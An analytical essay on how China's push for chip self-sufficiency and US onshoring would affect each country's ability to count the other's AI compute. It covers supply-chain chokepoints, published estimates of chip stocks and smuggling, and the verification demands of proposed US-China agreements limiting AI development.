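# How Chinese chip self-sufficiency and US onshoring would change what each country can see of the other's AI compute

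## How each country estimates the other's AI chips today

AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known example, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of these chips working together, and serving it to users takes more, so the number of AI chips a country holds roughly limits how much AI it can develop and use. Researchers call the computing power these chips provide "compute". A country's compute stock is all the AI chips it holds on a given date.

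The United States and China each have reasons to want to know how many AI chips the other has, and neither publishes a figure. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022 and needs to know whether the restrictions work. Any agreement to limit AI development would also depend on such figures, because a limit on chips does little if one side cannot tell how many the other has. So far, outsiders have estimated Chinese output partly from what Chinese firms buy abroad, and US output from company accounts and from the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that do most of the manufacturing for US designers.

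Two developments could weaken both methods. China is working towards self-sufficiency, meaning making chips, and the tools and materials for them, without foreign suppliers. The United States is onshoring, meaning building chip factories and packaging plants at home.

Satellites can find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or an office block. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open analysis, and they could not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government were actively hiding its sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend putting more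 weight on tracking chips and their supply chain than on searching for buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so any single building is less informative, while the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch.

### From design to server

Four US companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) design most of the world's AI chips. All four have their chips made by foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' specifications.

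The foundry prints the design onto a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon, layer by layer, using lithography machines that project patterns of light onto the surface. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines are the older generation. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines print finer patterns in fewer steps, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Export rules keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, uses DUV. TSMC in Taiwan is the dominant foundry worldwide. In the *Methodology* for its chip components data, Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a figure of 90 percent, with a range of 85 to 95, for TSMC's share of world capacity in the most advanced processes, those labelled 5 nanometres and below.

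Each finished wafer produces dozens of usable logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Some dies on every wafer are defective, and the share that works is called the yield. Outside estimates of chip output depend heavily on the yield, because a foundry can double its output by doubling its yield, without buying more machines.

A logic die can only compute as fast as data reaches it, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which consists of stacked memory dies with very fast connections. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. By the end of 2025, it made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the chips from the four US designers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

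Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks into one working chip. In the standard method, which TSMC calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and stacks sit side by side on a thin silicon layer that connects them. TSMC packages nearly all high-end AI chips. A packaging failure is expensive because it can ruin both the logic die and the memory.

Server makers then mount the packages on boards and build them into racks. Nvidia often sells to these firms rather than to the final user, so even its own accounts do not always show where a chip ends up. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished and about eight weeks after packaging starts. Installation in a data centre can add weeks or months.

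Several of these steps depend on chokepoint inputs, such as EUV machines, HBM and CoWoS packaging. Chip production needs these inputs, and only a few firms, all outside China, supply them at scale. Because there are so few suppliers, the United States can restrict the inputs and outsiders can count them.

### Why inputs put a ceiling on output

Every AI chip of a given model needs a fixed number of logic dies, a fixed number of HBM stacks and one trip through the packaging line. Output therefore cannot exceed what the scarcest of these allows:

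chips ≤ the smallest of (working logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip), (number of chips the packaging lines can handle)

Suppose a hypothetical country makes only one AI chip, which uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. In one year it obtains 1,000,000 working dies, enough for 500,000 chips, and buys 2,400,000 HBM stacks, enough for 300,000. Its packaging lines can handle 400,000 chips. The HBM supply therefore limits it to 300,000 chips that year, leaving 400,000 dies unused and a quarter of its packaging capacity idle.

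An outsider who can count all three inputs also gets 300,000. If the country then begins to make its own HBM in a factory that reports nothing, the outsider can no longer use the memory count, and the lowest remaining upper limit comes from packaging.

| Inputs an outsider can still count | Input that sets the ceiling | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies, HBM, packaging | HBM | 300,000 |
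| Logic dies, packaging | Packaging | 400,000 |
| Logic dies | Logic dies | 500,000 |
| None | None | No ceiling from inputs |

The country's real output could be the same in every row, perhaps 300,000 chips. The rows differ in how many more chips it could be making without outsiders being able to tell. Partial knowledge helps. If an outsider knows that the country has between 2,000,000 and 3,600,000 HBM stacks, the ceiling on its output lies between 250,000 chips and 400,000, the most its packaging capacity allows.

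Real counts are messier than this, in a few ways that come up again and again in the argument over Chinese output.

Counting parts gives only an upper limit on the number of chips made, because some packages fail. If one in ten fails, 300,000 sets of parts give 270,000 chips. Estimates also have to account for parts stockpiled in earlier years, which add to this year's supply. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before a new round of US export controls effectively closed the market. At eight stacks per chip, as in the invented example, that month's shipments would be enough for 875,000 chips, and the buyers could draw on the stacks for years afterwards.

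A count of HBM stacks or packaging capacity is a fairly tight guide to the output of AI chips, while a count of logic wafers is a loose one unless the outsider also knows what else the foundry is making. Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use leading-edge logic wafers, and the four US designers consumed only about 11 percent of the world's supply in 2024 and 2025. But they took roughly 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in late 2025 and nearly all the HBM in the second half of that year.

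Lithography machines give an even looser estimate of AI chip output than HBM stacks do. Each HBM stack is used in only one chip, but a lithography machine prints wafers for years. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how many hours the machine runs, how many passes each wafer needs, what share of wafers goes to AI chips and how many dies work, and an error in any of these carries through to the result.

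The scarcest input also changes over time. Packaging was the tightest constraint on the US designers in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM replaced it during 2025, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit as Nvidia and others move to 3-nanometre processes. An analyst who keeps tracking an old bottleneck will still have a valid upper limit on chip production, but a higher one than necessary.

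For US-designed chips, data on inputs mostly serve as a check. Epoch AI starts from sales of finished chips, calculates how many wafers and memory stacks those sales imply, and compares the result with independent supply figures. For example, TSMC reported $8.01 billion of revenue from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which implies about 400,000 wafers at a median price of $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated about 385,000. The two estimates are within 4 percent of each other and are much better than anything available for a Chinese foundry's advanced wafers, although both depend on guesses about prices or shipments that TSMC does not publish.

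### Who owns the world's AI chips

A new AI chip can do several times the work of an old one, so estimates usually convert chips to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

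The unit is based on chips' specifications, and real performance can fall short of them. This matters especially for China, where Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power by rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) warns that rated speed may not reflect chips' performance in use.

That April count covers the leading AI chips sold in recent years, through the end of 2025. Five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the total computing power. Google held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent.

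Koopmanschap and Barten give the same count in absolute numbers. Of 20.2 million "chips" worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a named owner, attributed 1.12 million to China and put the other 3.36 million in a category that mixes smaller known companies with unknown ones. These are almost certainly H100e and not physical chips, since Google's 5 million H100e are a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could probably trace much of the 3.36 million with more work, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. Finding a chip is much harder than tracing its owner, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the total.

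The 5 percent for China leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls. In a separate report from April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1.12 million gives about 1.8 million H100e, or close to 9 percent of the world total. The low and high ends give 1.4 million and 2.7 million. Epoch AI began including smuggled chips in its count of owners on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Figures published before and after that date are not comparable, so a rise in China's share from 5 percent to nearly 10 is not evidence of a sudden surge in Chinese purchases.

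Other counts are similar but not identical. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the channels through which China gets compute and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a count based on customs records, which tracks where chips went rather than who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that by this count, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

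These figures go out of date quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 1.8 million that China appears to have held in total at the end of 2025.

### What each government can see of the other

The United States estimates China's AI chips mainly from what foreign firms sell to it. It issues the licences under which Nvidia sells there, and allied suppliers have records of the lithography machines and HBM stacks they shipped to Chinese buyers. Trade statistics can reveal some of the chips that reach China without a licence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent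 with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

There is no comparable paper trail for chips that Chinese companies design, make and use at home. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates US chip volumes largely from revenue and earnings commentary, but has to rely on third-party analysts for Huawei's. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on China's computing infrastructure as a lower bound, and left China out of a chart of planned AI clusters because they had too little information.

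China's estimates of US AI chips rest largely on public documents. Nvidia told investors that its five largest customers accounted for a little over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. TSMC publishes its revenue by process generation every quarter. China can also learn from Taiwanese trade data and from its own position as a supplier of parts and materials. Both governments presumably have intelligence sources too, but outsiders cannot tell how good they are. ChinaTalk could only hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

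Visibility here means how narrow a range one country can put around the other's output or stock of AI chips. It can be measured by dividing the top of the range by the bottom, so a lower ratio means better visibility. The ratio is about 2.7 for ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute and about 1.5 for Epoch AI's estimate of Google's TPUs, which runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. The two are not strictly comparable, since one covers a whole country and the other a single product line, and Epoch AI acknowledges that most of its ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. Even so, the range for the American chips is still clearly narrower, and forecasts for 2026 show the same imbalance. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites a single figure for American output but a range for Huawei's output whose top is 2.6 times its bottom.

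The visibility gap is the difference in how precisely each country can estimate the other's AI chips. It currently favours China, which can estimate the output of the United States and its partners more closely than the United States can estimate Chinese output. This advantage is proportional, and China's uncertainty may well be larger when measured in number of chips. The range for Google's TPUs is 1.4 million H100e wide, which is more than the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributed to China before it added smuggled chips.

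The gap between the two countries' uncertainty can shrink while each becomes less certain about the other's output. Suppose the United States estimates Chinese output at 1 million to 2 million H100e a year, a ratio of 2 between the high and low ends, while China estimates US-aligned output at 10 million to 12 million, a ratio of 1.2. The gap between the ratios is 0.8. Some years later, Chinese firms make their own memory, more US-designed chips come from plants in Arizona, and the ratios have risen to 2.5 and 2, which narrows the gap to 0.5.

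## The case that Chinese output will become harder to count

Two detailed proposals for a US-Chinese agreement on AI rely on the same few suppliers that outsiders use today to estimate Chinese output. If China no longer needed those suppliers, the parties to a later agreement would have less evidence to check each other's claims. Both proposals explain why a narrow supply chain makes chips easy to track, but the claim that Chinese self-sufficiency would make output harder to count is mostly inference.

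### Agreements that rely on a narrow supply chain

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Their agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000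 in total in 2025, together outside a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues rely on the concentration of the supply chain to keep new chips within this system. The reasoning appears at more length in a closely related draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. In their notes to Article VI, which covers chip production, the drafters cite the dominance of a few firms, such as Nvidia and TSMC, and add that perhaps two or three plants in the world can run the 5-nanometre process used for most AI chips. They conclude that the supply chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate".

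The drafters suggest that monitors start with HBM production and logic dies, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly, and also track EUV machines. They expect little disruption to the rest of the chip industry. Some of the same production lines also make smartphone chips, but an inspector can recognise an AI chip by its large memory and by the circuits it devotes to multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI.

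Most of this describes production outside China. SMIC has no EUV machines, so an inspector would learn nothing about its lines by monitoring them, and a Chinese memory maker would add a supplier that no foreign government oversees. The drafters have a similar concern. Their treaty presumes approval for sales of AI chips between member states but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a chip lasts only a few years while a factory can produce for many. They are especially concerned that a country might join the treaty, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw, and China is already building its supply chain before any treaty exists.

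If monitoring production proved infeasible, the proposed fallback is a ban on all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to check that chip factories were making only other products, which they could not do at a factory they did not know about.

Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. But they warn that some developments would rule out robust monitoring, and that these become more likely the longer governments wait. They include the loosening of supply-chain bottlenecks, the spread of hardware, and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

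### What Plan A expects to trace

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, recommends a different kind of agreement, called Plan A. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but allow AI development to continue in data centres that both can inspect.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, describes control over new chips as easy because only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. He counts SMIC among those factories, alongside TSMC and Intel. Under the plan, each government would order its companies and factories to ship only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check.

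He thinks finding the existing chips is slightly harder. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

Those records are good evidence for chips that foreign companies made or sold. When SMIC makes an Ascend chip for Huawei and Huawei sells it to a Chinese cloud company, every customer record is in China. The 98.5 percent estimate is therefore more reliable if China imports much of its compute than if it makes nearly all of it.

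The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that, at the start of the deal, China could secretly hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that the United States would detect the project.

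Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under inspection, which would leave at most 1.5 percent hidden. The supplement's figure is 1.4 percent of the world's chips, which is a much larger number. Suppose the world has 200 million H100e, the scenario's figure for the start of 2029, and China has a tenth of them. Then 1.5 percent of China's chips is 300,000 H100e, while 1.4 percent of the world's is 2.8 million, or 14 percent of China's total. The supplement's wording is the better guide to what the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide.

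One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world total. The scenario predicts that such a project would progress slowly, because compute is a key driver of AI progress and about half of the other 200 million H100e would be used openly for AI research. A hidden project can use other people's algorithms once they leak or are published, but not their chips. This is one reason Plan A lets the monitored stock of compute keep growing.

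The supplement's estimate covers diversion that begins a year before the deal. If Chinese factories had already been producing chips for several years with no foreign records of their output, China could have an unknown stock before that year began, and the estimate's range would presumably have to be wider.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary of Alexander's post, reports that the plan assumes ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible. The plan contains no such deadline, and the summary appears to merge two separate points in the post. Alexander estimates that a covert project with 1.5 percent of compute would need a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The risk of untrackable compute comes from better chips and algorithms, which he thinks could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a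 university laboratory's hardware, a few decades from now. Neither figure is a forecast of when Chinese chip factories would become hard to monitor.

### How the count would get worse

Much of China's compute can currently be traced through records held abroad. One forecaster expects legally imported Nvidia H200 chips to provide about 60 percent of the compute China acquires in 2026, and Huawei's Ascend chips about 25 percent. Smuggled chips, and Ascends that foreign factories make for Huawei through intermediaries, account for the rest. The United States has licence records for the H200s, and foreign suppliers' sales records help in counting the Ascends.

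Self-sufficiency would make these records less informative one input at a time. Once a Chinese company makes HBM in quantity, foreign HBM sales would no longer show the most chips China could finish. Once China makes its own lithography machines, a list of every machine ASML delivered would still show what those machines could produce, but that would be a minimum for China's wafer capacity instead of a maximum. The timing is uncertain, and China may replace foreign memory suppliers well before it can replace foreign lithography.

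China is also adding chip factories. SemiAnalysis estimated, conservatively by its own account, that SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It added that Huawei is building its own factories and that export controls do not cover all of them. An analyst who knows SMIC well could still miss a large part of China's total output.

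An error in one year's count carries over to later years, because a country's compute stock includes chips from earlier years. If an outsider misses 100,000 H100e of Chinese production in one year, the estimate of the stock stays 100,000 H100e too low until those chips go out of use, even if the outsider counts every later year correctly.

Old figures would also be hard to correct. When a Korean company ships memory to China, a record of the sale stays in Korea, and an analyst who finds it five years later can revise the estimate for the year of the sale. When a Chinese company supplies a Chinese factory, the only records are in China. Inspectors who arrived under a later agreement could count every chip that left the factory from then on, but for earlier years they would depend largely on the factory's own files, which China would have had time to alter.

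This would matter most at the start of an agreement, when each side declares the chips it already has (a baseline declaration). The United States would compare China's declaration with its own estimate. If that estimate ranged from 5 million to 10 million H100e and China declared 6 million, the United States could not tell from the estimate whether China had 6 million or 9 million.

### Four years of errors

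A hypothetical example shows how quickly the errors could add up. Suppose China makes 0.5 million H100e in the first year and doubles its output each year, reaching 4 million in the fourth. In one scenario, outsiders miss 15 percent of production every year. In the other, the share they miss rises from 15 percent in the first year to 25, 40 and then 60 percent as foreign records disappear. Quantities in the table are in millions of H100e.

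| Year | Output | Missed at a constant 15% | Running total | Missed at a rising rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 (15%) | 0.075 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.25 (25%) | 0.325 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.8 (40%) | 1.125 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.125 | 2.4 (60%) | 3.525 |

After four years, outsiders have missed about 1.1 million H100e at the constant rate and about 3.5 million at the rising rate. Both totals pass 500,000, the size of the covert project in Plan A's scenario, during the third year. At the constant rate, this happens because there is more to count, not because outsiders get worse at counting.

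In this example, growth in output adds more to the total error than secrecy does. If output stayed at 0.5 million a year, a constant 15 percent error would add up to 0.3 million over the four years, and the rising errors would add up to 0.7 million. Doubling output each year with a constant 15 percent error gives a larger total than either.

The SMIC forecast implies that wafer capacity will grow by about a third a year. For Chinese output to double every year, China would also need higher yields, faster chips, a larger share of wafers for AI or a big contribution from Huawei's factories. Even doubling every year would be slower than the recent growth in worldwide sales of AI compute.

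These sums assume that outsiders err in the same direction every year. If the errors were independent, an overestimate in one year would partly cancel an underestimate in another. Each percentage would then stand for the typical size of that year's error, and the typical error in the stock would be the square root of the sum of the squared yearly errors.

| Case | Missed chips if errors all go one way | Typical error if errors are independent |
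|---|---|---|
| Flat output, 15% error | 0.3 million | 0.15 million |
| Flat output, rising error | 0.7 million | 0.39 million |
| Doubling output, 15% error | 1.1 million | 0.69 million |
| Doubling output, rising error | 3.5 million | 2.5 million |

If each year's error is independent, the errors partly cancel, so with output doubling and a constant 15 percent error, the total error passes 500,000 in the fourth year instead of the third. Cancellation helps much less when the percentage error also rises, because the fourth year's error then makes up most of the total and the smaller errors from earlier years can offset little of it.

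Real errors would probably fall between these two assumptions, and closer to the first. An analyst who assumes that 40 percent of a factory's dies work when the true yield is 50 percent will undercount its output by a fifth every year until someone corrects the assumption. Deliberate concealment would also make estimates too low. Mistakes about stockpiles, or about how many wafers went to AI chips each year, are more likely to vary from year to year.

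Outsiders can also overestimate Chinese output, for example by assuming that factories run at full capacity when they don't. Such an error could wreck an agreement. If the United States believed that China had 7 million H100e and China honestly declared 5 million, the declaration would look like cheating.

### How much error an agreement could tolerate

An error that is tolerable under one agreement can make another unworkable. In a world with 200 million H100e, the 1.1 million from the constant case is about 0.6 percent of all compute, within the range that the AI Futures Project already allows for. The 3.5 million from the rising case is almost 1.8 percent, above the top of that range. If the errors were independent, the rising case would give about 1.3 percent, just under the top.

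A full halt leaves much less room for error. In an online discussion of Plan A, one commenter proposed that governments dismantle chip factories. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain one under a long halt, because everyone else would have stood still. If the tolerance is 100,000 H100e, both versions of the hypothetical example fail in the second year.

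The limits Scher and colleagues propose are strict in the same way. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 500,000 of them together could carry out the 10^24 operations of a banned training run in about half an hour.

Even if some chips went uncounted, China would still have to house and power them without being detected. At an estimated 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, 500,000 H100s would need about 500 megawatts, as much as 50 sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing speed. The plan rates US detection of a project that size as very probable, but expresses less confidence in this than in its other reasons for expecting the deal to hold.

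Today's estimates are already too imprecise to pass a test of 500,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range for smuggled chips that is about 1.3 million H100e wide. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, close to the bottom of the range, and the rest is estimated undetected smuggling. ChinaTalk's range for all of China's compute is 3 million wide. Self-sufficiency might reduce part of this uncertainty, because China would have less reason to smuggle chips if it made enough at home. The forecast that China's compute will become harder to count therefore depends on unrecorded domestic production growing faster than smuggling declines.

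Chips also wear out, which limits how long an old error matters. The commenter who proposed dismantling the factories believed that most GPUs fail after about five years of use. If so, the 2.4 million H100e missed in the fourth year of the rising case would mostly have failed by about the ninth. A covert project that needed more than a decade, as in Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, would outlast its original chips and need replacements. If an agreement put inspectors in every known factory, those replacements would have to come from a factory the inspectors had not found.

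## The case that Chinese output will remain countable

A hidden chip factory would be much harder to build than a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can make frontier AI chips in secret today, because the factory would be too large and complex to build covertly. They expect this to hold for the coming years but cite no evidence for it.

Koopmanschap and Barten also consider whether an agreement would first fail at monitoring known chips, tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. As developers learn to do more with less compute, the agreement has to control smaller and smaller groups of chips, which quickly become harder to find. For example, 100 H100e fit into a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. Covert factories would eventually become feasible too, since a smaller project needs a smaller factory. But Koopmanschap and Barten think the factory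 would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

If so, the United States could lose most of its foreign sales records and still know which Chinese factories to inspect. Several Chinese chip companies also now publish accounts, and a poor estimate of Chinese output may do little harm if China makes only a few percent of the world's AI compute.

### Hiding a factory

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, illustrates the scale of memory factories. It makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and HBM is made by stacking DRAM dies. According to CXMT's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the draft prospectus for its Shanghai share listing, the main factory building in Hefei has about 329,000 square metres of floor space, compared with roughly 2,000 for a data centre holding 10,000 H100e. CXMT bought 2.1 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of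 2025, an average of about 490 megawatts, or 49 times the load of the smallest data centre that satellites reliably find. The prospectus also states that making DRAM takes several hundred steps and that a single new factory costs more than $10 billion.

China could not hide an industry of that size, but a covert project would not need one. If each wafer has room for 60 AI dies, a quarter of them work, and each working die provides 0.4 H100e, one wafer yields 6 H100e. A factory would then need about 7,000 wafers a month to make 500,000 H100e a year, the size of the covert project in Plan A's scenario. Outside estimates imply that CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. The covert factory would be about a fortieth of that size, and if it used as much electricity per wafer as CXMT, it would draw under 20 megawatts.

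This comparison is rough, because advanced logic dies need different processing from memory. Even a small factory would need at least one machine for each kind of step, a supply of specialised chemicals, someone to repair the machines, a hidden source of HBM and a hidden packaging line. So the claim that covert factories are infeasible rests more on their complexity than on their size.

Staff are another source of information. CXMT paid 3.9 billion yuan to and on behalf of its employees in 2024, which would cover nearly 8,000 people even at 500,000 yuan each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on AI, with satellite images and open sources as weaker supplements. Three of the six rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper rates the effectiveness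 of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The proposals concern the use of AI chips rather than their manufacture, but a chip factory also has many employees who could reveal a violation.

Undeclared production inside a known factory seems more likely than a secret factory. Chinese foundries make their most advanced chips on the same generation of lithography machines that they use for older chips, so a company could convert an existing line without a new building. Satellite images don't show the machines inside a factory, which account for 93 percent of the original cost of CXMT's fixed assets, compared with 6 percent for buildings.

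Even an exact count of a factory's wafers would leave a wide range of estimates for its AI chip output. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips, phone processors and the main products of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, all on closely related processes. Its yield on Cambricon's largest dies is about 20 percent, according to Bloomberg figures in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Suppose outsiders knew exactly how many advanced wafers SMIC processed, but knew only that 30 to 60 percent went to AI chips and that 20 to 40 percent of the dies worked. Their highest estimate of AI chip output would be four times their lowest, a wider range than ChinaTalk gives for all of China's compute.

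Inspectors inside the factory could narrow this range by counting dies and chips as they left the line. Koopmanschap and Barten assume a similar arrangement, in which monitors track every new chip from the factory to its data centre and any factory they cannot track has to stop production. They do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their argument therefore better supports the claim that Chinese output would be countable under an agreement than the claim that outsiders could count it without one.

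Estimating how much compute could be in hidden data centres depends partly on counting chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the roughly one million chips that analysts could not trace to an owner as an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If China made several million chips that nobody outside the country had counted, that limit would be too low.

### What listed chip companies publish

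When a Chinese company replaces a foreign supplier, outsiders may lose the supplier's sales records but gain the Chinese company's accounts, if it is publicly listed. CXMT's shares began trading on 27 July 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. YMTC, another large memory maker, has begun preparing to list, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). SMIC, Cambricon and two smaller designers of AI chips, Moore Threads and Biren, are already listed.

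CXMT's draft prospectus lists buildings as small as a 20-square-metre gatehouse but does not give the company's production capacity. The company reports that its factories ran at 85 percent of capacity in 2022 and 95 percent in the first half of 2025, but without the capacity figure, readers cannot convert those percentages into a number of wafers.

Readers can estimate growth indirectly from other figures in the document. CXMT reports how much electricity and water it bought. It also reports its spending on blank silicon wafers and an index of the price it paid for them, which together give the change in the quantity it bought.

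| Purchases | 2023 compared with 2022 | 2024 compared with 2023 | First half of 2025, doubled, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | +44% | +63% | +30% |
| Water | +37% | +58% | +27% |
| Silicon wafers | +24% | +59% | −12% |

All three measures suggest that production grew by about 60 percent in 2024. They disagree for the first half of 2025, perhaps because CXMT was using up wafers it had bought earlier. They also show only growth, not the level of production. CXMT spent 853 million yuan on silicon wafers in 2024 but does not disclose the price it paid for each. That sum would buy 2.1 million wafers at 400 yuan each or 1.4 million at 600 yuan.

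Revenue is an even worse guide to output, because memory prices change so quickly. CXMT's half-year report summary, *长鑫科技集团股份有限公司2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), gives revenue of 150.3 billion yuan, almost ten times the figure a year earlier. Its capacity is growing far more slowly, by about a third in 2026, according to outside estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026). In its prospectus, CXMT credited its rapid first-quarter growth to rising prices, as 王 (2026) reports in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*. Even CXMT did not predict the full effect. In May it forecast first-half revenue of 110 billion to 120 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026), and the result was at least a quarter higher.

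For AI chips, the most useful figure would be the number of HBM stacks, which CXMT does not give in its sales breakdown. The breakdown lists DDR, the memory in servers and PCs; LPDDR, the low-power kind in phones; and other products and services, which brought in 371 million yuan in the first half of 2025. If CXMT sold any HBM in that period and counted it under "other", the total was small. The final prospectus of July 2026 contains no HBM project either, according to Tom's Hardware, but CXMT describes about 28 billion of the 57.9 billion yuan it raised only as working capital. Any figure for its HBM production has to come from outside models, such as SemiAnalysis's estimate that about 25 percent of CXMT's HBM3 stacks work.

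Who uses CXMT's memory is also hard to trace. Among its largest customers, CXMT names only GigaDevice, a chip company that CXMT's chairman controls. It refers to the others, and to its main suppliers, by letters such as "Customer B" and "Supplier A". Even the customers' names might not show where the memory went, because distributors accounted for 86 percent of sales in 2024 and 73 percent in the first half of 2025. CXMT also withholds the names of at least five subsidiaries. Global Times, however, lists Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Tencent among CXMT's main clients, and Tom's Hardware reports a five-year agreement to supply ByteDance with more than $7 billion of server memory.

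CXMT's published disclosures are harder to falsify than an official statement about national output. Its auditor, the Chinese member firm of Deloitte, compared a sample of sales with orders, invoices and delivery records, asked customers to confirm balances, and visited or interviewed the main ones. The Shanghai exchange also asked CXMT about its customers, revenue, costs and margins, and the company answered in *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的问询函的回复* (2025). Inspectors under a later agreement could use the records behind these documents. That would partly address the worry that China could rewrite a factory's history before they arrived, because a convincing change would also require the customers' and auditor's records to match.

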